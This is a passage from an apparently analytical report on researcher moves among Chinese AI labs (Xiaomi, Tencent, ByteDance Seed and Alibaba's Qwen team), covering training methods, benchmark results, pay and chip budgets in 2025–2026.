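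Xiaomi's researchers also changed how the model learns from successful answers. Plain GRPO gives every program that passes its tests the same advantage, even if one is elegant and another barely works. For many coding tasks, they added a second model that inspects and ranks the programs. Suppose two of four attempts pass. With rewards of 1 and 0, and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, each success has an advantage of +0.5. If the grader gives the better program a quality factor of 1 and the clumsier one 0.5, their advantages become about +0.67 and +0.33, so the model learns more from the better program while the total stays the same.

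In a trial on the smaller V2.6 model, scores with this grading kept rising through step 52. Without it, the model's attempts grew longer, more of them hit the length limit, and progress became hard to sustain.

V2-Flash introduced a way of combining several specialist models, which Xiaomi calls multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The team first trains separate teachers for fields such as mathematics and programming. The student then writes its own answers, and the teacher for that field judges every token by comparing probabilities:

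$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)}$$

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 40% and the student gives it 20%, the advantage is log 2, or about +0.69, and the student becomes more likely to write that token. Unlike GRPO, this method scores each token separately. It raised the student's score on AIME 2025 from 89.3% to 94.1%, slightly above its best teacher's. On BrowseComp it closed only about a third of the gap to the teacher, and the student got worse at creative writing.

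DeepSeek used a similar approach in V4 four months later, with more than ten teacher models, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). DeepSeek may not have copied Xiaomi, since the general technique was older, but by then each company could use the other's published ideas.

Xiaomi's reports cite separate papers on these two methods, each with an F. Luo as last author. The last author is usually the senior researcher who led the work, so this is good evidence that she directed the research, but not that she had the ideas.

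### People and money

MiMo-7B had 21 core authors, while V2.6 lists about 80 core contributors and 70 others. Press accounts of Luo's move name no colleague who followed her from DeepSeek, so the growth came mainly from elsewhere, including Xiaomi's own staff. Wallstreetcn reported that the company already had 1,200 people working on AI in December 2024.

In spring 2026 Luo said her team of 100 had almost no hierarchy. She had told each member to exchange at least 100 messages a day with the agent OpenClaw, and said the team now did as much research in three to four weeks as it had previously done in about 40. If her estimate is even partly right, better tools account for some of the progress since she arrived.

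Xiaomi also had more chips. It was building a cluster of 10,000 when the first reports of her recruitment appeared, according to Pandaily. In March 2026, Lei promised to invest at least $8.7 billion in AI over three years, or about 20 billion yuan a year.

Xiaomi evidently thinks hiring her was worthwhile, since it promoted her to grade 22, the highest on its internal scale, about ten months after she joined. The promotion coincided with the release of V2.6 and followed a July reorganisation that widened her responsibilities, according to Báo Mới's *“Thiên tài AI” 9X La Phúc Lỵ*. The promotion is some evidence of her contribution, because her managers know far more about her work than outsiders do, but companies also tend to promote the head of a successful project when the success has other causes.

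### Estimating what one researcher adds

Xiaomi's scores don't measure how much Luo improved MiMo, because they don't show how good the models would have been without her. MiMo was already strong in April 2025, and the larger budget would have produced better models under almost any competent leader. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, reached a similar level without her. Its Kimi-K2-Thinking scored about the same as V2-Flash on AIME 2025 and slightly lower on SWE-bench Verified, though it is more than three times as large.

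Xiaomi did not need Luo to start training good models, and DeepSeek released V3.2 and V4 after she left. She may still have had a large effect at Xiaomi. She had helped build V2 and could have saved the company months of failed experiments as it moved from 7 billion parameters to a trillion, but a technical report would not record any mistakes she prevented.

Dated internal records would help most, because they could show which decisions on V2-Flash the team had made before Luo became involved, what she changed, and how her choices performed against the earlier plan in small trials. Xiaomi ran such a trial on its grading method, but it cannot train the same model once with Luo as head of research and once without her.

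The best outsiders can do is compare companies that hired a sought-after researcher with companies that made an offer and were turned down. Guo's move may eventually allow such a comparison, if Alibaba and Tencent did compete for him. But one case would be weak evidence, because ByteDance's larger budget alone could put it ahead. A convincing estimate would need dozens of cases, along with figures for each company's chips and staff, which most companies do not publish.

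## Tencent's recruiting from ByteDance's Seed division

Around the time Seed was recruiting Guo from DeepSeek, Tencent was recruiting from Seed on a larger scale, hiring about 30 people in a year, mostly to build training systems and prepare data. Tencent's Hunyuan models have improved quickly since then, though Tencent also bought far more chips and put a new scientist in charge. Seed lost useful experience, but its own work shows little sign of damage.

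### How many people left Seed

On 10 April 2026 the Chinese technology site DoNews reported that more than 70 people had left Seed in about a year, 30 of them for AI infrastructure jobs at Tencent. Three days later, KrASIA's *ByteDance's Seed team loses 70 staff* gave the total as about 70 technical employees, with nearly 30 joining Tencent to work on infrastructure and data systems.

Neither outlet says in its summary who counted the departures or how. Such counts normally come from recruiters, former colleagues and public profiles, so they are more likely to include well-known engineers than obscure ones. DoNews wrote in its headline that rivals had poached all 70, but in its summary only that they had left. Some may have left to start companies or for other reasons unrelated to a rival's offer.

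Seed has close to 2,000 people, so 70 departures come to about 3.5% a year, and the 30 moves to Tencent to 1.5%. If Seed was growing and averaged only 1,500 people over that year, the overall rate was 4.7%. Either figure would be low for a large technology company. The count probably includes only departures that someone thought worth recording, though Seed may instead be unusually good at keeping people. The total depends heavily on who is counted. In November 2025, GMT8 Press' *ByteSeed has seen another core member leave* (2025) counted just seven departures that year because it included only core researchers.

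An average for the whole division can also hide a serious loss in one part of it. If 20 of the people who went to Tencent came from an infrastructure team of 200, that team would have lost 10% of its staff to one rival. The figure of 200 is invented, since Seed does not publish the team's size.

### The people Tencent hired and what it offered

Few of the recruits have been named. VietTimes, citing 36Kr, reported that Xiao Xuefeng, who had led Seed's visual AI platform group, and Zhang Chi, an infrastructure specialist, joined Tencent to help build its training infrastructure. Other former Seed staff joined Tencent's research groups. Cheng, also drawing on 36Kr's reporting, wrote in *Tencent’s Hunyuan may shift toward world models after leadership change* that Tencent had recruited several people from Seed's infrastructure and post-training teams.

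The Information presented the hiring as a change of attitude at Tencent, which had seemed to be staying out of the AI race. The company reportedly offered some people up to double their current pay.

Tencent's offer of double pay is worth less to engineers who would forfeit unvested shares by leaving ByteDance. Suppose an engineer earns 2 million yuan a year at ByteDance and would forfeit 3 million yuan of awards. Tencent's offer would add 2 million yuan a year, so the engineer would need a year and a half to make up the loss. Doubao shares, ByteDance's main response to poaching, lengthen that period.

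### Why Tencent wanted infrastructure and data engineers

ByteDance Seed's infrastructure team is responsible for distributed training, reinforcement learning software, fast inference and compilers, which translate programs into instructions for different kinds of chips.

Training has to be distributed because a large model does not fit on one chip. In a common set-up, training takes about 16 bytes of memory for each parameter, to hold the parameter, the latest adjustment to it and running averages of earlier adjustments. Hy4, the large model Tencent released in November 2026, has 770 billion parameters and would need about 12.3 trillion bytes, enough to fill 154 chips with 80 billion bytes of memory each before processing any text. Engineers split the model among many chips that exchange results at every step, so a slow chip delays all the others and a broken one can stop the run.

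Breakdowns are common at this scale. If a company trains on 10,000 chips and each fails once every three years, there are about nine failures a day. If the system saves its progress every hour and takes ten minutes to restart, each failure wastes 40 minutes on average, which adds up to six hours a day. Saving every ten minutes and restarting in three would cut the loss to a little over an hour a day. The company would get about a quarter more training from the same chips without changing the model.

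Reinforcement learning wastes time in a different way, because the model has to finish its attempts before it can learn from them. If 15 of 16 attempts at a programming task take ten minutes each and the other takes an hour, a system that waits for all 16 uses only 22% of its available time. Engineers can fill the gaps by starting other tasks early, but some attempts then come from a slightly outdated version of the model, which the training method has to correct for.

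Data pipelines collect text, remove duplicates, filter out bad material and mix the rest in the right proportions. They must also catch mistakes before training starts. LatePost reported that a faulty batch of data in late May 2026 directly hurt the performance of Tencent's Hy3 model, about a month before its release, according to Cheng. An unnamed source said that Yao Shunyu stressed to the team how much data mattered and threatened to remove them if they repeated the mistake. By then Tencent had hired most of the people in the April count, including some to work on data, so recruiting had not solved the problem.

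Hunyuan was weak partly because of Tencent's own choices. When DeepSeek became popular in early 2025, Tencent adopted its models and gave Hunyuan lower priority, according to CIW's *Tencent’s AI gamble runs through WeChat*. In December 2025, Tencent set up separate units for AI infrastructure, AI data and a data computing platform. It rebuilt Hunyuan's infrastructure in February 2026, according to Exame's *Tencent lança novo modelo e diz superar Z.ai e Moonshot* (2026). Reports of the Seed hires appeared a month later but didn't include starting dates, so the recruits may have helped rebuild the infrastructure or may only have taken it over afterward.

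### Yao Shunyu's control of models and infrastructure

Yao was 27 when he joined Tencent. As a doctoral student at Princeton, he worked on ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, for example by searching for a fact and then deciding what to look up next. VietTimes' *Rời OpenAI về Trung Quốc ở tuổi 27* reports that he joined OpenAI in August 2024 and led development of its first agent that could operate a computer.

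Tencent's chief AI scientist, who heads both the language-model and AI Infra departments, reports directly to the company's president, Liu Chiping. CIW calls this unusual because senior technical staff at large Chinese companies normally report to the head of a business group.

Having one person in charge of both departments makes it easier to weigh a model's scores against the cost of running it. Researchers who don't have to pay for chips may choose a design that scores slightly better but costs far more to run. Tencent's smaller model, Hy4 flash, shows the benefit of considering both. For every token it has read, a model keeps intermediate results in a part of memory called the KV cache. Tencent (2026) says that this cache is 24 times smaller in Hy4 flash than in Hy3. The same amount of cache memory can therefore hold up to 24 times as many conversations of the same length.

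Yao did not have complete control at first. According to Caixin Global, after Tencent closed its AI Lab in March 2026, the head of the multimodal department, which built models for images, video and sound, reported to Lu Shan, the president of Tencent's Technology and Engineering Group, rather than to Yao.

The merger of 23 July brought that department under Yao too, as part of a new foundation-model department. He now oversees research on language, images, video, reinforcement learning and agents, according to the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網. Tencent said the merger would make research more efficient. The merger also made Yao responsible for multimodal AI, where Tencent had yet to distinguish itself, as Caixin's *Tencent Folds Multimodal, LLM Teams Into New AI Unit* (2026) noted.

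Besides hiring researchers, Tencent bought a stake in DeepSeek and invested in the laboratory of Lin Junyang, Qwen's former technical head.

### The Hunyuan models since the hires

Tencent released four versions of its main model between April and November 2026, about one every two months, and then a cheaper one.

| Model | Release | Parameters (active) | Reported standing | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
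| Hy3 preview | 23 April | – | 42 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where the median for open models of similar size was 28 | Artificial Analysis |
| Hy3 | 6 July | 295 billion | Close to Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Tencent |
| Hy4 preview | 28 August | 770 billion (49 billion) | Slightly ahead of GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Tencent |
| Hy4 | 4 November | 770 billion | Second among Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index | Artificial Analysis, as cited by Tencent |
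| Hy4 flash | 17 November | 224 billion (12 billion) | Slightly better than Hy4 preview, at a thirteenth of the cost per task | Tencent |

Dataconomy's *Hy3-preview (Reasoning)* (2026) gives the score for Hy3 preview. Hy4's ranking is the best evidence that Tencent has caught up with most Chinese rivals, because Artificial Analysis is independent of the company. Tencent gave Hy4's rank but not its score, so the two results don't show how much the models improved.

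Tencent's own comparison of Hy4 preview with its rivals is much weaker evidence. *Hy4 Preview* reports that 163 Tencent employees judged answers to 203 engineering tasks without knowing which model had written them. Against GLM 5.3, Hy4 preview won 95 comparisons (46.8%), lost 82 (40.4%) and tied the rest. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance more than a third of the time. Against Kimi K3, it won 104 and lost 83, a gap that would appear by chance about one time in seven. The test therefore supports the claim that Hy4 preview was about as good as the other two on Tencent's kind of work, but not that it was better.

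However, Hy4 preview ranked only 23rd on Code Arena's web programming leaderboard, according to The News International's *Tencent's new Hy4 AI model Is 2.6 times bigger than Hy3*. Tencent acknowledged that the model spent too long reasoning about complex tasks and checked its own work too often.

Tencent's models still improved greatly at long programming tasks. According to Exame, Tencent reported that its score on DeepSWE, a test of software projects, rose from 28.0% with Hy3 to 64.3% with Hy4 preview. Xiaomi reported 71.9% for MiMo-V2.6-Pro that autumn. Each company ran its own tests, possibly with different harnesses, so a difference of a few points means little. But Tencent reached a similar level without Xiaomi's head start.

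The final version of Hy4 can also understand images, which earlier models in the series could not. In Tencent's tests, it beat GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on every task and had mixed results against Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to 聯合新聞網's *騰訊混元發布新一代大語言模式Hy4 稱可與智譜、月之暗面媲美*, Hy4's developers conceded that it was still well behind the best closed models. They named research mathematics, long programming projects and difficult questions about images among its weaknesses.

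People outside Tencent cannot tell how much of this progress came from the former Seed staff. Hy4 has 2.6 times as many parameters as Hy3, and a larger model would normally do better whoever built the training system. The pace of releases is stronger evidence that the Seed staff contributed, because a team can release a major version every two months only if its training runs seldom fail and its data are ready on time. Tencent hired people from Seed to do that kind of work. A rebuilt system, more chips and a new leader would also have helped.

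### Limits of the strategy

Good engineers get more out of each chip, but they can't make up for having far fewer chips. Yao repeatedly pressed Tencent's executives for more computing power, a Hunyuan researcher told 36Kr. Tencent's capital spending in 2025 was 79.2 billion yuan, while Alibaba spent 126 billion in the year to March 2026, according to Cheng. Bloomberg reported that ByteDance was considering spending as much as $70 billion (about 475 billion yuan) in 2026. That figure, roughly three times ByteDance's reported AI budget, includes data centres and other construction.

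Tencent has since increased its spending sharply, to 31.9 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026 and apparently 52.8 billion in the second, which together exceed its total for 2025. At that rate it would spend about 170 billion yuan in a year, and ByteDance's reported maximum would still be 2.8 times as much. Even if the recruits from Seed made Tencent's chips 1.3 times as productive, a gain similar to what ByteDance got from its MegaScale system, that would make up only a small part of the difference.

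Tencent made less progress with images and video. It released an image generator in September 2025 and a video generator that November, but no other new multimodal model until at least August 2026, according to Yicai Global. The video generator could not produce matching sound together with the video, while ByteDance, Alibaba and Kling, the video business of the short-video company Kuaishou, all improved this capability during 2026.

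Several people working on images and video also left or lost influence after Yao took over. Zhong Zhao, who headed Hunyuan's work on algorithms for generating images and video, left in July. Hu Han, who led research on understanding images, reportedly resigned that month. A source close to Tencent told Yicai Global that the role of Bo Liefeng, the former head of the multimodal department, would probably change. Tian Yonglong, who had worked with Yao at OpenAI, joined in early July and was likely to become the real head of multimodal work.

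Pang Tianyu's short stay at Tencent seems to be part of the same upheaval. Pang, previously at Sea AI Lab in Singapore, announced in January 2026 that he was joining the multimodal department's exploration centre, according to *Another Young Scientist Joins Tencent as Principal Scientist of Hunyuan* (Sun, 2026). Tencent said he would start on 4 February as a chief research scientist and lead reinforcement learning for multimodal models, according to KrASIA's *Tencent hires Pang Tianyu for Hunyuan*.

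He left after less than nine months, VietTimes reported, citing unnamed Chinese media from late November. If that is right, he had left by early November, just over three months after Tencent merged his department into Yao's. VietTimes gave no reason. The merger may have changed his job, or he may just as easily have had a better offer. His departure is also weak evidence about the recruiting from ByteDance, because he came from Singapore and worked on a different part of Hunyuan from most of the Seed hires.

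Giving Yao so much authority also carries a risk, because if he left, Tencent would have to replace the head of its infrastructure, language and multimodal research all at once. In May 2026, rumours spread online that he was about to quit. Tencent called them "completely unfounded", according to Yicai Global. Two months later it enlarged his department, and on 8 October he was still chief AI scientist and sat beside Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, at a meeting with Guangdong's Communist Party secretary.

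### Whether Seed gained or lost

Seed lost people to American companies and start-ups as well as to Tencent. Qiao Siyuan, a core member of its language-model team, left for Meta in late 2025. He had worked at Google and joined ByteDance early that year, after Wu Yonghui arrived to lead Seed, according to GMT8 Press' *ByteDance Seed's core member of the language model team, Qiao Siyuan* (2025). Jiang Lu, who led research on video generation, had moved to Apple a few months earlier. Tian Zhi, another core member of the visual team, left at about the same time.

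Others became founders. Yang Jianchao, a former head of multimodal work at ByteDance, started a company in 2025 to build video models and planned to raise $50 million, according to DoNews. The site also counted more than 30 AI companies founded by ByteDance alumni that had raised money. That count includes founders from all parts of ByteDance, so most of them may never have worked at Seed.

Seed also gained Wu, who oversees all its foundation-model research, and very probably Guo. It plans to recruit about 100 people from the graduating class of 2027, more than the 70 who left. New graduates cannot immediately do the work of engineers who have kept a training run going on 10,000 chips, so Seed probably gained staff and senior researchers but lost some infrastructure experience.

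That loss does not seem to have slowed Seed much. Seed released new models through the spring and summer, and in the second half of the year ByteDance was discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters, according to TechNode. This would be over six times the size of Hy4. The plan was at an early stage, but ByteDance would probably not consider it if it doubted its training systems.

Tencent can gain more from such a move than ByteDance loses. An engineer who leaves takes knowledge of what worked and what failed, but ByteDance keeps the software and the colleagues who know how to run it. The main harm to ByteDance is a stronger competitor, and so far that harm is limited. In mid-2026 ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, had more than 340 million monthly users and Tencent's, Yuanbao, had just over 100 million, according to CIW.

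## Departures from Alibaba's Qwen team

Tongyi Lab, the Alibaba unit that develops Qwen, lost leading researchers to ByteDance, Tencent, JD, Meta and a start-up. Accounts of why they left mention computing resources and control over research more often than pay. The Qwen models kept improving after the researchers left, and by August 2026 they compared better with Chinese rivals than they had in January.

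| Person | Work at Alibaba | Left | Destination | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou Chang | Technical lead of Qwen | Mid-2024 | ByteDance's Seed | Lack of computing resources |
| Bo Liefeng | Computer vision | 2025 | Tencent | – |
| Yan Zhijie | Head of speech | 2025 | JD | – |
| Hui Binyuan | Head of code models | January 2026 | Meta | – |
| Lin Junyang | Technical lead of Qwen | March 2026 | His own company | Probably the plan to split his team |
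| Yu Bowen | Head of post-training | March 2026 | Reportedly Seed | – |

### Zhou Chang's move to ByteDance

Zhou joined Alibaba in 2017 and from 2020 led M6, an early model for both text and images, according to Tech Buzz China's *ZHOU Chang (周畅)* (2026). He then became technical lead of Qwen. Alibaba released Qwen2 in June 2024, shortly before he left, and it topped Hugging Face's ranking of open models, ahead of Meta's Llama 3-70B, according to 东方财富网's reprint of an article from The Paper, *Seedance核心研发负责人周畅被曝离职？* (2026).

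Caixin's *In Depth* (2026) reports that he blamed his departure on a lack of computing resources, and that ByteDance's higher spending on computing helped attract him. His explanation is believable because Qwen staff were still making the same complaint two years later. After he left, Alibaba took him to arbitration over his non-compete agreement.

At Seed, Zhou first worked on world models, which predict how an environment will change, and on models that combine language, images and sound. In July 2025 Yang Jianchao, who ran image and video generation, told colleagues he was taking a break, and Zhou took over his work. By July 2026 Zhou's responsibilities also included robotics.

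His best-known product there is Seedance 2.0, a video generator from February 2026. The producer of the Chinese video game Black Myth: Wukong called it the strongest in the world. The Paper names Zhou as one of the main developers, while Caixin describes the model as the first big success of Zhou's superior, Wu Yonghui. Zhou had been in charge of video for only seven months, so Yang's team had probably done some of the groundwork.

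Video is also the only field in which ByteDance has a clear advantage, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in 聯合新聞網's *字節跳動拚AI代理賽道 擬推出類似Meta Muse的AI助手*. Its language models, the kind Zhou led at Alibaba, have yet to reach the top of the main international rankings. ByteDance therefore got good results from Zhou in a different job from the one he was known for.

In October 2026 a rumour spread that Zhou had handed in his notice to start a company, perhaps in robotics, and that investment funds, large technology companies and AI start-ups had approached him. People close to ByteDance told The Paper on 26 October that he had not left. This does not contradict the rumour, because he could have handed in his notice and still be at work.

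### The other exits before March 2026

Yan had run speech research at Alibaba since 2015. In August 2025 he became head of the speech laboratory at the research institute of JD, an e-commerce rival, according to Z Finance's *Yan Zhijie, former head of Alibaba Tongyi Voice, joined JD Exploration Research* (2025), which relied on unnamed sources. Bo went to Tencent, where he headed the multimodal department. Both men worked outside the core Qwen language team, so their departures did less direct damage to Qwen than the later ones.

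Alibaba was also moving people into the lab. Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that Alibaba hired the scientist Steven Hoi in January 2025 to work on its consumer products and transferred him to Tongyi Lab later that year. This strengthened the lab but gave Qwen's leaders a new internal competitor, since Hoi's team and Qwen both worked on models for controlling robots.

Hui, who led Qwen's code models, was in his twenties when he left for Meta in January 2026. Lin then took over the code team and was advertising jobs on it a week before he resigned. Alibaba had hired Hui, Yu and Lin, the three leaders it lost that winter, straight from university and trained them.

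Yu resigned on the same day that Lin's exit became public, according to Caixin's *Alibaba’s AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026). Nine days later, KrASIA's *ByteDance hires former Qwen lead* reported that Yu had joined Seed to oversee post-training for visual models and multimodal interaction, though ByteDance had not replied to its questions. Zhou works in both fields, so Yu would probably be working for him. Zhou led Qwen when Yu joined the team, and that connection may have mattered as much as the job itself, although no source says so.

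### Lin Junyang and the plan to split the team

Caixin's *In Profile* (2026) reports that Lin studied English and then linguistics before joining Alibaba in 2019, and that Alibaba put him in charge of the Qwen project in late 2022. It adds that in 2025, at 32, he became the youngest person at P10, one of the company's highest technical grades. Cheng writes that Lin took over in 2022 after Zhou Chang left, but Zhou stayed until 2024, so the two probably shared the leadership for a time.

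Lin resigned on the afternoon of 3 March 2026 and announced it on X shortly after midnight, without giving a reason. Alibaba's shares fell by as much as 4.5% in Hong Kong that day, more than the wider market, according to *Alibaba Group's AI Head, Who Warned Of US-China Tech Gap, Steps Down*, a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV. 36Kr confirmed that Lin had submitted the resignation himself, despite rumours that Alibaba had forced him out.

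LatePost thought a reorganisation was the likely cause, according to Geopolitechs's translation. Lin's team had its own groups for pre-training, post-training and infrastructure, and it built models for text, code and images. Tongyi Lab planned to split the team by function and merge the parts with other teams in the lab, including Wan, which makes image and video models, and Bailing, which works on speech. The plan would have left Lin in charge of a smaller area.

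He had argued for the opposite. If a model keeps misreading tables, for example, the post-training group can teach it to avoid the worst mistakes, but the cause may be that the pre-training data contained few tables. A leader in charge of both groups can have more tables included in the next pre-training run, whereas a pre-training group in a separate department has other priorities and may not hear about the problem.

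Lin's approach also caused duplication. From 2025 he tried to combine work on language, images, video and code, and his team proposed merging with Wan. When that failed, the team built its own image generator, Qwen-Image. It also worked on speech and robotics, as other teams in the lab did, and began setting up an infrastructure group in mid-2025, although Alibaba Cloud already had an infrastructure platform. Alibaba had good reason to question paying for duplicate work when chips were scarce.

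Tencent gave Yao control of both models and infrastructure, roughly what Lin wanted, while ByteDance organises its main models by stage of training. Both companies have made good progress, so their experience does not show which structure is better.

At an emergency staff meeting on 4 March, Alibaba managers said that they were expanding the Qwen team, that the changes had nothing to do with internal politics, and that foundation models were the whole group's first priority. Jiang Fang, who heads personnel, admitted that they had explained the changes badly. Alibaba's account is compatible with LatePost's, because a team can get more people and money while its leader loses authority.

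Lin has not publicly explained his exit in detail. His side of the dispute comes from colleagues, unnamed sources and his earlier remarks about how to organise research. But LatePost, 36Kr and Caixin all describe the disagreement over structure, which makes it the best-supported explanation.

### Open models and the need for revenue

Developers have downloaded Qwen models more than a billion times and made over 200,000 variants of them. Alibaba hopes that companies will try a free model, build a product on it and then rent computers from Alibaba Cloud to run it. But they can run the same model on anyone's computers, so the income is hard to measure. Some people inside Alibaba also thought that free models reduced sales of paid access. ByteDance, a strong competitor in cloud services, kept its main models closed.

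Results in early 2026 added to the pressure. Alibaba spent heavily to promote its Qwen app over the Lunar New Year but did not get much closer to ByteDance's Doubao. LatePost reported that some executives called Qwen3.5, released during the holiday, a "half-finished product".

The reorganisation explains Lin's exit better than this dispute does. Alibaba had already stopped releasing the weights (the trained parameters) of its best models in late 2025, while he was still in charge. It is also unclear how much of the open strategy, for which Lin became famous, was his. Former staff told 36Kr that he and Zhou Chang had pushed for it, but insiders told Caixin that it was set by Zhou Jingren, the head of Tongyi Lab, whose reorganisation plan reduced Lin's role.

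### The shortage of chips and staff

At the March meeting, employees asked why start-ups could easily rent computing power from Alibaba Cloud when Alibaba's own researchers could not get enough. Zhou Jingren replied that resources had long been tight and that the difference had several historical causes. He said a broader plan was on the way but gave no details.

The shortage came from how Alibaba divided its chips as well as how many it had. Its capital spending was well above Tencent's, but a cloud company loses rental income whenever it gives chips to its own researchers. At $2 per chip-hour, 1,000 chips rented out all year bring in about $17.5 million, while an experiment on them may produce nothing.

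Serving existing users also takes up chips. Lin told a Beijing forum in January that OpenAI devoted a massive amount of computing power to next-generation research, while Chinese companies used most of theirs just to meet demand. Caixin reported that he put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in AI within three to five years at about 20%.

Staff also complained about limits on hiring. Their team was far smaller than Seed, which 36Kr had earlier counted at nearly 2,000 people. That count may have included support staff, since Bloomberg put Seed at about 1,000 researchers and engineers in November 2026. Even Bloomberg's figure is nearly ten times the size of Qwen's core team.

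### Lin's new company

LatePost reported that investors urged Lin to start a company while large employers offered him jobs. In August 2026 he announced Pragmatik Labs, a Shanghai company that will develop agents for office work and for the physical world, which probably means robots. The company had no model, product or demonstration then, according to The Next Web's *The man who built Qwen has a new lab*.

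Two venture capital firms, Gaorong Ventures and HSG (formerly Sequoia China), led the investment. Tencent and a 10-billion-yuan fund financed entirely by the Shanghai government also took part. The Information put the company's value at around $2 billion, including the new money. In May it had reported that Lin wanted to raise several hundred million dollars at that valuation. Neither Lin nor his backers have confirmed the valuation.

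A valuation of this size makes it hard for employers to compete on pay. LatePost's best-case estimate of Guo Daya's pay was about $59 million over four years, while a founder with 3% of a $2 billion company has $60 million on paper. An AI executive at ByteDance described Lin as "at least a USD 100 million talent", a sum equal to 5% of Pragmatik's valuation. Lin's stake in Pragmatik is not public.

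A founder's shares are also riskier than the valuation suggests. Suppose investors pay $300 million for 15% of the company and, as is common, have the right to get their money back first. If another company later buys it for $300 million, the investors can take all of it, leaving the founder with nothing. An employee at ByteDance or Alibaba would still have received a salary, and can hold shares in a business that already has customers.

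Lin also gained the control over his research that he was losing at Alibaba. Nobody at Pragmatik can move his robotics work to a rival team. But starting a company does not solve the shortage of chips. At $2 per chip-hour, $300 million would rent 10,000 chips for about 20 months, with nothing left for salaries. ByteDance's chip budget for 2026 is about 40 times that sum.

Tencent invested in Lin's lab, Pragmatik, rather than hiring him or losing him to a competitor. As an investor, it gains if Pragmatik succeeds, but it cannot direct Lin as an employer could. Machine Heart's *Lin Junyang’s New AI Lab Targets $2 B Valuation* reports that Lin recruited from Tencent as well as from ByteDance and abroad, so Tencent may have helped fund the hiring of its own employees.

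### How Alibaba responded

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, accepted Lin's resignation on 5 March. Eddie Wu would coordinate the new support group for foundation models with Zhou Jingren and the company's technology chief, Wu Zeming, according to Reuters' *Alibaba forms task force to boost AI development after Qwen chief's exit* (2026).

The number of departures was in dispute. The Decoder's *Alibaba's chief AI developer quits, taking key team members with him*, citing 36Kr, also named Kaixin Li, who worked on Qwen3.5 and its visual models, among those leaving, and reported that several younger researchers had quit that day. Alibaba said that the team was stable and that there had been no collective departure, according to 鄭 in *Qwen千問換帥 阿里雲CTO周靖人代管一號位 骨幹林俊暘近突離職*. Both statements could be true, since "collective" is vague.

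Alibaba already had a candidate for Yu's job in Zhou Hao, who had spent about four years at Google DeepMind. There he worked on several versions of Gemini and led reinforcement learning for multi-step tasks on Gemini 3.0. He joined Alibaba in January 2026, two months before the March exits, so his hiring was not a response to them. He started at its Quark search business and soon moved to Tongyi Lab. Sun (2026), writing for TMTPost, saw his arrival as the start of a change in Qwen's technical direction. Some staff feared that he would replace Lin, and his arrival was among the things they questioned at the meeting.

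LatePost reported that Zhou Hao would take over post-training, but about a week later 鄭 wrote that Liu Dayiheng, the head of pre-training, was temporarily running post-training and coding as well. That spring, Alibaba also reportedly offered Guo the job of leading post-training. If all three reports are right, the company had not settled on Zhou Hao, or was willing to put Guo above him. Liu's temporary role put pre-training and post-training under one person, much as Lin had wanted.

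The larger structure changed three times in three months, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *阿里巴巴首席科学家周靖人离职？阿里集团辟谣* (2026):

- On 16 March Alibaba put Tongyi Lab, the Qwen app and three other AI businesses into a new group, Alibaba Token Hub, under Wu.
- On 8 April it turned Tongyi Lab into a business unit under Zhou Jingren, who gave up his post as technology chief of Alibaba Cloud.
- On 8 June it merged that unit with an AI laboratory from its shopping business to form Token Foundry, which Wu runs directly. Zhou Jingren became Alibaba's chief scientist and began setting up a research institute.

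Zhou Jingren received a higher title, and Southern Metropolis Daily described these changes as a rise in his importance. But direct control of the Qwen models passed to Wu only three months after Zhou had stepped in for Lin. A rumour soon followed that Zhou had resigned too, and on 14 June Alibaba called it entirely false.

The merger also brought in Zheng Bo, the shopping business's chief scientist, along with two new models, including the video generator HappyHorse, according to Yicai's *Alibaba Tightens AI Organization Further by Setting Up Token Foundry Unit*. So Alibaba was filling gaps from inside the group as well as by hiring.

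### The Qwen models after the exits

An investor told 36Kr in March that losing the group could delay Qwen by six months to a year. Results on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, show no such delay:

| Release | Model | Weights | Result at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Closed | 40, behind Kimi K2.5 (47), DeepSeek V3.2 (42) and GLM-4.7 (42) |
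| By summer 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | Closed | Seventh overall, in the top rank of Chinese models |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Open, with conditions | 56, behind Kimi K3 (57) but ahead of GLM-5.2 (51) |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | Open | 52, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna |

The January scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Qwen 3 Max Thinking Benchmarks and Analysis* (2026). The ranking of the next model comes from *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, and the August scores for the largest model come from The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*. Scores can be safely compared only with others from the same time. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* gives a September version of the model just 34, almost certainly because the index had become harder.

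Qwen3.8-Max was thorough but expensive to run. On GDPval-AA, the test of professional work, it beat Kimi K3 but took 64 steps per task, compared with 14 for Qwen3.7-Max. The test sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so the input grows much faster than the number of steps, and Qwen3.8-Max processed 15 times as much text as its predecessor.

The smaller model is the more surprising success. By the figures in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026), it has 27 billion parameters and scored one point below versions of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro that are about 28 and 63 times as large. Small open models were a speciality of Lin's team, which released four of them the day before he resigned, and the people who stayed evidently knew how to make them.

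These results show that the team could make rapid progress without Lin, but his departure may still have hurt Alibaba. The first models after March probably used data and experiments from his time, and Alibaba had promised the team more resources, partly because he left. Qwen might have done better still with both him and those resources.

Alibaba has gone back and forth on open models since then. It released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max but requires a separate licence for companies that earn more than $50 million a year from selling access to the model or from coding assistants built on it, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. In November it kept its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed and promised smaller versions soon. Alibaba said the model scored near the top of coding tests, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba unveils new flagship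 AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

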